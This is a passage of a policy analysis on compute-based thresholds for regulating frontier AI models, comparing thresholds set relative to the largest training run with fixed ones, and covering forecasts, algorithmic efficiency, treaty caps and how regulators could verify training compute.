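The relative count is less stable than Kumar and Manning's medians suggest. Between the conservative and aggressive scenarios it grows nearly nineteenfold, while the total above 10^26 grows about ninefold, so the relative count is proportionally harder to predict. Its range is smaller in absolute terms, however, and an office can plan for 3 to 56 new models a year more easily than for a stock of 61 to 528.

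Epoch AI chose the near-frontier count as an input, so its scenarios can't confirm that the count will be stable. Its median extends the growth of 11% a year since 2010, which gives about 7 to 9 models a year from 2025 to 2028, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI calls this trend weak, and it includes a period when few models came close to the record (the historical median is 3 a year).

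One detail in the projection does support the simplified formula. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, which makes s about 0.2. For that value, the formula gives between 11 and 12 models, and Epoch AI's own count for 2030 is 11. However, the two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than evidence that either forecast is accurate.

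To test the method's predictions, Epoch AI fitted it to data up to 2022 and compared the results with the number of new models in 2024. Across the four highest thresholds, the predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. Errors of this size are tolerable for a fixed threshold that a hundred models will soon exceed, but they could amount to half of the 10 or 15 models that a relative rule covers each year.

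The shape of the distribution is another source of uncertainty. Epoch AI found no clear trend in it, but the shape varies so much from year to year that fitting to 2017 instead of 2010 can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI also used judgement in setting the scenarios. Early versions required more electricity than the world was likely to have for AI in 2030, so it cut the median cost of the largest cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion.

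### What the database leaves out

Both forecasts describe the models in one database, but a law will cover a somewhat different set. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes a collection of over two thousand models. A subset are notable, meaning that they set a new state of the art, cost a great deal to train, attracted many citations or users, or matter historically.

Nearly every large model counts as notable, but many smaller ones don't. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a level two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Only 156 of them counted as notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. At that distance, the true number of models could be four or more times the projection. A rule with k = 10 covers models within the well-documented range. With k = 100, a legislature should expect noticeably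 more models than forecast.

Models that nobody outside the company knows about are missing from the count, whatever their size. A statute that covers models from the start of training, or models for internal use, will apply to some of these.

The total also depends on whether modified models count separately. Epoch AI counts new training runs, so it lists DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further. Under guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a modified model is a separate model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. As developers put more compute into post-training, more variants will exceed that threshold, and a regulator that counts each of them will have a longer list than Epoch AI's.

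The compute estimates themselves also contain errors. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Such errors matter most when the distance is narrow. With a k of 3.2, an error of a factor of 2.2 covers about two-thirds of the range on a logarithmic scale.

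### The forecasts against 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The most careful public count was therefore between 33 and 55, and Kumar and Manning's figure of about 30 for April 2025 fits the lower end. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens more models to cross the threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the direction of both forecasts.

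The same list gives a rough check on the relative count. Grok-3 was the largest run of early 2025, so with k = 10 the line would be at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models released in the first half of that year are estimated to exceed it: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another five have no estimate but may also exceed it: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video model Veo 3. Doubling this half-year count of 4 to 9 gives 8 to 18 for the whole of 2025. That range includes Kumar and Manning's forecast but is too wide to show whether it is more accurate than Epoch AI's lower one.

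Claude Sonnet 4 may not belong in the count, because it is above the line by less than 10% on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. The count would also change under the quarterly snapshot that Kumar and Manning propose. Gemini Ultra would have been the reference until the end of March, so the line would have stayed at 5 × 10^24 for those three months and covered several more models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

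The number of models above 10^26 FLOP seems to be below Epoch AI's median forecast of 10 by the start of 2026. The mid-2025 list has Grok-3 and, with low confidence, Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI's later figure for Grok 4 adds a third. Developers often publish nothing about compute, so the real number may well be higher, but there is a good explanation for the shortfall. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* traces it to GPT-4.5, a very large model that, in the view of an Epoch AI analyst, OpenAI considered worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last, and continuing that pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5, but OpenAI trained a smaller model.

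The projection of 30 models by the start of 2027 also looks doubtful, because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. An Anthropic employee clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong. A reply there notes that the statement does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Even so, Anthropic, one of the three or four most prolific frontier developers, has added only a few models to the total. The disclosure also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, since that figure would mean Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than a model from 2025.

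Advocates of moving thresholds still cite the projection. In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cited its figures of 30 and over 200 as a reason for Congress to require a definition that changes with capability. The projection was fifteen months old by then, and legislators shouldn't rely on its dates.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the relative count has not risen as the slow growth of the record would predict. With GPT-6 Astra as the reference run, the line is just under 10^26 FLOP, and many of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably below it. World computing capacity grew about sixfold in the year and a half after Grok-3, at Emberson's rate, while the largest known run only about doubled. If developers had kept spending the same fraction of compute on training models for release, s would have fallen from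 0.16 to about 0.05 and some 40 to 50 models a year would now be within a factor of ten of Astra. Much of the new compute has presumably gone into serving users and running experiments instead, so the share in step 2 of Kumar and Manning's method has fallen. For a relative rule adopted today, 10 to 20 models a year is still a reasonable planning figure, but a regulator should have the budget to handle twice that in a year when the record doesn't grow.

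## Testing whether the moving line exempts dangerous models

A steady caseload is only worth having if the models that drop out of it no longer need watching, and that depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from what the model can do, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is just as dangerous after a rival trains a bigger one. But the same model becomes safer as the frontier advances if it was dangerous because it was ahead of all others, with abilities that nobody had studied or prepared for. Kumar and Manning leave the question open, writing that the case for a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk follows the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier.

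The EU's AI Act uses both a moving standard and a fixed threshold. It applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a group that changes over time, because a law referring to the most advanced models of a particular date would have named the date. Yet the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the European Commission changes it.

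### How fast each line loosens

Both kinds of threshold let through more capable models as time passes. The speed is easy to work out. Let M be the largest run today. If the record grows g times a year, the relative threshold M / k rises to M × g^t / k after t years. Meanwhile, better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by e each year, so a developer can match today's largest model with M / e^t. The new model escapes the rule when

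M / e^t < M × g^t / k

This rearranges to (g × e)^t > k, and taking logarithms gives the time until the escape:

t = ln k / (ln g + ln e)

With k = 10, g = 4.5 (the middle of the range in older papers) and e = 3, t is 0.88 years, or about 11 months. In that time, starting from GPT-6 Astra, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to match Astra falls from 10^27 to the same figure. After that, anyone can build a model that matches Astra without taking on any duties. If methods stopped improving, reaching that point would take about 18 months, which is also how long Astra itself would stay above the threshold.

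For a fixed threshold F, growth in the record doesn't matter, and the formula becomes

t = ln (M / F) / ln e

California's fixed line of 10^26 FLOP starts at the same level as the relative line. It also ends up exempting models as capable as Astra, but only after about 25 months, more than twice as long as the relative line takes. A relative rule would need a k of about 230 to take that long. By the formula in the previous section, with the largest run taking 16% of the year's training compute, a rule with that k would cover about 34 new models a year instead of 14.

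Since Grok-3, the record has grown by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, and at that pace the relative line holds for 18 months instead of 11. Growth may speed up again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that money pays for serving users, but both companies could afford much larger runs.

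### How fast methods improve

The value of e is much less certain than that of g. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, collects estimates whose error bars range from 1.1× to 300× per year.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives an estimate near the bottom of the range. It studies a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest fixes the data and model size, and its entrants' methods imply a gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Adding the benefit of better data raises this to roughly 2.2 times a year.

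The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts this to 2.83 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it alongside a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of 6.

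The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks over time the smallest training run to have reached each of several capability levels. The compute needed to reach a level falls by a factor of 60 a year on a weighted average across the levels, or 16 on the median. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used much the same method as a cross-check and found annual reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but it treats these results as unreliable.

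The next table puts some of these values into the two formulas, with g = 4.5. Both lines start at a tenth of today's record.

| Estimate | e | Months until the relative line fails | Months until the fixed line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data | 1.6 | 14 | 59 |
| Gundlach, better data | 2.2 | 12 | 35 |
| The usual figure | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 8 | 15 |
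| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 5 | 7 |

The choice between a fixed line and a relative one matters most if methods improve slowly. At Gundlach's lowest figure for the rate of improvement, a fixed line works for almost five years and a relative one for little more than a year. At MIRI's highest figure, both fail within seven months, and legislators should ask whether training compute is worth regulating at all.

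For a coverage rule, e should measure how quickly other developers can catch up with an existing capability by any means. Most of the lower estimates leave some of those means out. Gundlach's contest excludes post-training and copying from stronger models, and Epoch AI says that none of the estimates it collected fully captures post-training. This omission is large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found reasoning models to be as big an improvement, on some benchmarks, as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The high estimates have faults too. MIRI fits many of its trends to a handful of models, and developers increasingly tune new models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates the gain.

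Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. For developers catching up with the frontier, 10 seems a sensible central value, with 3 as the low case. At those rates, a line that stays at one-tenth of the largest training run (k = 10) would keep covering new models as capable as today's largest for 7 to 11 months. A line fixed at one-tenth of today's largest run would cover them for 12 to 25 months.

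The threshold has to fall by a factor of e each year to keep covering the same capability. The formula in Anderljung and colleagues' appendix was meant to do roughly this. Heim and Koessler treat e as the upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, since society may also get better at coping with models of a given capability. The burden on small developers and the regulator is a reason against lowering the threshold, since a lower one would cover startups and universities.

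A falling line is hard to write into law because e is uncertain. A line that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years if e is 3, but to 10^23 FLOP if e is 10. Hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by mid-2025.

### How a capability reaches smaller models

The formula shows when someone could build an equally capable model with less compute, but not who would. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the standard account in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start with what a developer can get for a given budget. Cheaper chips provide more compute for the same money, and better methods get more performance from that compute. Together, these gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer gets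 better performance for the same budget, so the richest stay ahead.

Their example has three developers: a company with a huge budget, a company with a moderate one and an individual. At first none of them can build a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the rich company becomes able to build one, then the moderate one, and finally the individual. By then the rich company has moved on to something more powerful. The cost can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

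In this story, a relative threshold rises with the rich company's largest training run. It covers Capability X when the capability is new and stops covering it at about the time the moderate company gets it. By the time the individual gets it, a fixed threshold has probably stopped covering it too.

Pilz and colleagues expect the real pattern to be less smooth. Leading companies slow the spread by keeping their best methods secret. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters gives everyone its capabilities immediately and permanently, and so does a thief who steals them.

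Distillation is another shortcut. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. Epoch AI describes an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction. With k = 10, a copy like that would be below the line on the day it was made, so the 11 months would never start. Language models have changed a great deal since BERT, and the same ratio may not hold for dangerous abilities in a frontier model. But any reduction of more than tenfold would be enough to put a copy of the largest model below the line.

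Ordinary differences between developers can be enough for one model to outperform another that used far more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, DeepSeek-V3 became the best open pretrained model with a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. MIRI compares two models from a single developer, the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests.

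DeepSeek's next model, R1, is a good test of the thresholds. It was released in January 2025, matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A relative rule with k = 10 would still have set the line at 5 × 10^24, a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute, and missed R1. The EU's line at 10^25 and every threshold at 10^26 also missed it. A relative rule with k = 32 would have covered it. R1 was well known, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* uses it as an example of Chinese open models closing in on American ones released only months before.

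R1 is stronger evidence against a narrow k than against relative thresholds in general, since a wide relative rule did better here than any of the fixed ones. Regulators could also count some of the compute behind a model's training data. The preamble to the EU's AI Act already includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it, which would be larger.

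### Whether a stronger model makes a weaker one safer

People who favour a moving line can accept all of this and still argue that the line is meant to catch dangers nobody has seen before. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to cover, because their abilities are the hardest to predict. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect the biggest spenders to encounter most dangerous capabilities first. Evaluators who have already examined fifteen models with a given capability will probably learn little from a sixteenth.

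That is a strong argument, but it depends on evaluators finding the danger while models that have it are still near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. If that takes a year, new models with the same capability may already be below the line by the time the regulator knows what to look for. The largest training run also doesn't always produce the most capable model. Anthropic disclosed that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with no more than 10^26 FLOP, so a new danger could first appear at or below today's k = 10 line.

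Time also helps defenders. Companies fix their software, governments write emergency plans, and the owners of the strongest models can use them for protection. Computer security is the best example, because defenders who search their own code with a stronger model can repair weaknesses before attackers with a weaker model find them. There, a model's danger does depend on how far it is behind the best. But the threshold rises as soon as a larger run enters the record, which may be before defenders have access to the new model or have started using it.

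Biology is different because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is no more useful for a task. If a model already gives a novice all the help needed to make a pathogen, that help is just as harmful after someone trains a model ten times larger, but the law no longer covers the first model. Some specialised biology models use too little training compute to reach any general threshold, fixed or moving. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP.

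A subtler defence of the moving line is that an older model adds little risk once similar ones are public. If anyone can already download three models that give the same help, putting duties on a fourth will protect few people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body of leading developers, describes a test of this kind, based on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a particular threat.

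M / k doesn't measure what is public. If the leading company trains a huge model and offers it only through a monitored service that refuses dangerous requests, the threshold still rises. Another company can then publish the parameters of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, free of any duties. That second model may be the first of its kind that a criminal can run without supervision, which adds a great deal of risk. Each exempt model that someone publishes also makes the next one look harmless by comparison, even if together they have made the world much more dangerous.

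Something similar could happen with a model that its developer can't control. A careful company might train the model, see the problem and lock it away, but Pilz and colleagues note that improving efficiency would still let others build the same thing in time. If that model's training run counts as M, the careful company has also raised the threshold for less careful ones, as the firm that trained model X did in the earlier example. Using the third-largest run as the reference makes this less likely, but a general increase in spending still raises the threshold, whether or not anyone is better protected.

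The remaining problem, a shortage of staff, is real. If a regulator receives eighty risk reports and has time for fifteen, it is better off with the fifteen that matter most. Kumar and Manning mention the alternative of lightening the duties for less risky models and hiring more people. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a regulator that raises the line to save work "accept[s] a higher level of risk for society". A legislature may reasonably accept that risk, but it should do so knowingly.

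On balance, distance from the frontier is a fair guide to where unknown dangers will appear, but a poor guide to where known dangers remain. The absolute view seems right for the risks that worry people most, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

### Duties that can move with the frontier

How much a mistaken exemption matters depends on what the law requires of covered models. Duties to notify the regulator, run tests and report the results produce information, and information about another model of a familiar kind becomes less useful as the frontier advances. A relative threshold therefore suits these duties quite well. If it wrongly exempts a model, the regulator learns less than it should have but can still ask questions later.

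Safeguards such as securing a model's parameters against theft or making it refuse to help with a pathogen are as useful in the model's third year as in its first. If test results determine which safeguards a model needs, as Heim and Koessler propose, a safeguard can stay in force after the compute line has risen above the model. But nobody has to test a new model that falls below the line, so a regulator needs some way to require testing.

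Limits on training can't work if they are tied to the largest run so far. If a treaty banned any run more than twice as large as the current record, each new record would raise the limit, and ten doublings would multiply it by about a thousand. Such a rule would at most slow developers down, and only if it also set a waiting time between records.

A treaty could instead forbid any new run above a tenth of the largest so far, M. If everyone obeys, M never changes, so the limit is a fixed number written as a fraction of M. If one country cheats with a run of 10^28 FLOP, the limit for everyone else rises from 10^26 to 10^27, and no arms control treaty should relax its limit in response to a violation.

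### The proposal to stop at 10^24 FLOP

The idea of a worldwide limit on training goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed version is now *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. They define superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could well cause human extinction, and that the United States and China should lead a coalition to keep anyone from building it until someone knows how to do so safely.

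The draft sorts new training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans them.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval in advance and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

People may keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and may train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition can make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it can change the numbers.

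A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and is about a thousandth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is so low. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. MIRI doesn't claim that the frontier models of late 2025 were dangerous in this sense. The gap between the limit and those models is a safety margin, partly to allow for better training methods. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect after one or two years. If e is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model that takes 3 to 9 times as much compute to train today.

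The margin would keep shrinking after that. With a ratio of 1,000, the formula for a fixed threshold implies that a permitted run could match Astra in a little over six years if e is 3, or in three years if e is 10. According to the draft, the ban may have to last for decades, so it can't depend on a number that becomes outdated so quickly. For this reason the draft also prohibits research into more efficient methods. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code before each run starts. These research controls are by far the most intrusive part of the proposal, and the arithmetic suggests that the limit wouldn't hold without them.

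There is some evidence that a cap on compute would slow the improvement of methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured gain comes from a few changes that help more at larger scale. In the paper's comparison, as reported by Epoch AI, a modern Transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, part of e results from g, and e would fall if runs stopped growing. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, far below anything a treaty would regulate. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data is another cause. Negotiators shouldn't rely on a cap to slow the improvement of methods in place of the research ban.

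An absolute limit has a large downside, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo benefits from more capable AI. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP will seem absurd to anyone who thinks the danger is remote. But people who share MIRI's view of the danger will consider a relative limit worse than useless, because it would let developers build superintelligence as long as they approached it in steps.

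Under a cap like this, a relative threshold for monitoring would stop moving. No lawful run could set a new record, so g would be 1 and the formula for the relative line would become the one for a fixed line. Where the threshold settled would depend on the reference run. If the reference were the largest run ever, the k = 10 threshold would stay at 10^26 FLOP because of Astra. That is a hundred times the legal maximum, so inspectors would have nothing to monitor. If the reference were the largest run of the past year, the threshold would fall within a year to 10^23 FLOP or lower, depending on how close to the cap developers trained. MIRI's own monitoring line, 10^22 FLOP, is a hundredth of its cap. A relative rule with k = 100 and a reference run exactly at the cap would give the same line, so the treaty might as well state the number.

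## Finding out how large the largest run is

A developer can apply a fixed threshold using only its own records. To apply T = M / k, it also needs M, the size of the reference run, which is another company's secret unless the developer did that run itself. Public estimates of the largest known run range from about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, to nearly 10^27, for GPT-6 Astra. With k = 10, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 using the lower estimate and almost 10^26 using the higher one. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have duties under the lower threshold but not under the higher one.

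Even leading AI developers are guessing at the size of their competitors' training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their figures, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, nine of which concern computing resources. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used for the final training run of their flagship model. Neither is close to the frontier (IBM's final pre-training run cost about $2 million). The developers whose models probably took the most compute, going by Epoch AI's estimates, disclosed the least about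 it. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero out of nine on compute, and Google and xAI scored one.

Companies also disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted for the Index agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies withhold compute figures because they see their investment in compute as a competitive advantage.

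Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 is a partial exception. It gave an upper bound of 10^26 FLOP for most of the year's Claude models, but no figure for any single model and no upper bound for the largest, which is the only one that could be the reference run. McCandlish accepted that even this disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. A few days later Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, called on the leading companies to publish the training compute of every model, and reminded OpenAI's Sam Altman of a recent promise to be "extremely transparent". If they all did, any developer could look up M, and much of the method described below would be unnecessary. A regulator would still have to check the figures, because a rule that depends on them gives companies new reasons to misreport them.

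### How far off the outside estimates are

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the institute applies the two standard calculations when the developer gives no figure. The hardware-based calculation often requires guessing what share of the chips' top speed the run achieved, and the guess is usually 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI said that an image model from 2020 took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that 2,500 V100 chips do in a day. Epoch AI assumed a number format in which each chip's top speed is 125 trillion operations per second and that the run achieved 30% of that speed, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

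Epoch AI had a compute figure for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. It grades its figures by their 90% confidence interval, which extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" figure, 10 for a "likely" one, and 31 for a "speculative" one. GPT-4's figure is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Its interval is 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

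Errors this large would make a relative rule nearly meaningless. The table applies the earlier formula, N = ln k / s, to a rule with k = 10, with the largest run again using 16% of the year's training compute. With no error, the rule covers about 14 new models a year.

| Grade of the estimate of M | Error at the edge of the interval | Models the rule covers if M is too high | Models the rule covers if M is too low |
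|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 8 | 21 |
| Likely | 10 times | only the largest | 29 |
| Speculative | 31 times | none | 36 |

In the worst case, the regulator sets the threshold three times higher than any run that exists.

Picking the largest of several estimates also adds a bias, because the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose five companies have each trained a model with exactly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI has an estimate for each that it rates "confident". If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the five estimates will typically be about 1.1 × 10^27, more than double the true figure. If the estimates are rated "likely" instead, the highest will typically be about five times the true figure. The median of the five has no such bias, which is another reason to measure from the third-largest run.

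### Who gains from a wrong figure

A wrong figure for M changes which companies have duties. Suppose M is 10^27 FLOP but the regulator believes it is 3.2 times smaller. The regulator then sets the threshold at about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, one and a half orders of magnitude below the true record instead of one. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026, the rule would cover 22 new models instead of 15. If the regulator instead overestimates M by the same factor, the threshold is only half an order of magnitude below the record, and the count falls to 7. The leading company can therefore impose duties on companies behind it by concealing compute, or relieve them of duties by exaggerating it.

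The leader loses little by concealing the size of its largest run. The rule covers its largest model whatever figure it gives, while its rivals have to pay for tests and reports on models that should have been exempt. Concealment also protects the leader's trade secrets, which it would want to do even without the law. The main deterrent is that the extra seven models may include some of the leader's own smaller ones if it has a wide range of products. For public safety, this error is the less worrying one, although it gives the regulator 50% more work.

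One company can lower the line only so far. If OpenAI hid Astra altogether, the next-largest run would become the reference. If that were Grok 4, M would halve, and the rule would cover about 19 models instead of 14. The line would fall further only if xAI hid its run too.

Nothing limits exaggeration in the same way. A single company can raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 by reporting a run of 10^28 FLOP, which exempts nearly every other model in the world. Developers with models a little above the old threshold would clearly benefit, and the company may be one of them if it also sells smaller models. It may also exaggerate simply to impress investors. In a treaty, a government whose companies train just above the threshold could have a state laboratory announce a record. MIRI's figure of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP implies that a 10^28 run would cost something like $10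 billion. Announcing one costs nothing, so a regulator should never raise the threshold based on an unaudited claim.

### Runs that nobody announces

If the largest run produced a model that the developer uses only internally, public estimates of M are too low, and smaller companies carry the burden just as they would if the leader had lied.

Compulsory reports could bring internal models into the calculation, but it isn't obvious that they should all raise the threshold. If they did, a secret model would exempt weaker models before anyone outside the company had seen what the secret model could do. The cautious solution is to apply the duties to an internal model as soon as it crosses the threshold, but to count it towards M only when the developer releases it.

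Runs in countries outside an agreement pose a harder problem. If the world's largest run takes place in one of them and M leaves it out, companies in the member states have duties for models further below the true frontier than the parties intended, while the developer of the largest run has none. If M includes an estimate of the foreign run, an exaggerated claim from a country that accepts no inspections can raise M and exempt models inside the agreement. Leaving such runs out is safer, though the companies with the extra duties will complain, with some justification.

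Outsiders can find out some things about foreign developers. Epoch AI obtained the research and development compute spending of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. But these totals cover experiments as well as training, so they give only a rough idea of how large a run might have been.

A single data centre large enough to change the figure for M would be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of top speed would complete about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is three times the EU's threshold but only a thirtieth of Astra's compute. To match Astra in the same time, a developer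 would need around 320,000 chips and 320 megawatts, or more than thirty small sites working together.

Satellite images can locate a data centre, but they can't show whether it spent the spring on one run of 10^27 FLOP or ten runs of 10^26. Outsiders also don't know where most chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the sites of only 15%.

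### The fixed line underneath

A relative threshold also needs an absolute one, because to find the largest run, somebody has to collect reports of every run above some fixed size. A law can't just order every developer near the frontier to report, because developers don't know how near they are.

In principle, the fixed line is only essential at the start. Once the regulator has published a threshold, any new record run will exceed it, so its developer will have duties, which can include reporting its compute. But if M is the largest run of the past year, M can fall, and the regulator then needs to know about runs below the old threshold. It also needs figures from developers just under the threshold to check that they are under it.

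A reporting line of 10^25 FLOP would be sensible today. It is a tenth of the threshold that Astra implies with k = 10, so it leaves room for M to fall or for an early estimate to be wrong. The EU's AI Act already uses the same number, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended it since June 2026 as the general threshold for large developers.

This reporting line will go out of date like any other fixed threshold, but the consequences are much milder. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A small office could handle 165 forms that each state a number and how the developer calculated it, but 165 risk assessments would overwhelm it. Officials can also raise the reporting line without exempting anyone from safety duties, provided they keep it well below the moving threshold. Better training methods don't undermine the line, because its only purpose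 is to find the run with the most compute.

Finding out how large the largest run is won't also reveal every dangerous model. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worried that treaties based on verifying compute might already be failing, since developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten, looking at enforcement, similarly conclude that detecting hidden sites is the first part of the system to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

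Existing laws supply some of what a relative rule would need:

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute used in training and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A model that never enters the EU market can escape these duties.
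- **United States.** President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and power.
- **California.** The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no compute figures. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe its approach as trusting companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify it.

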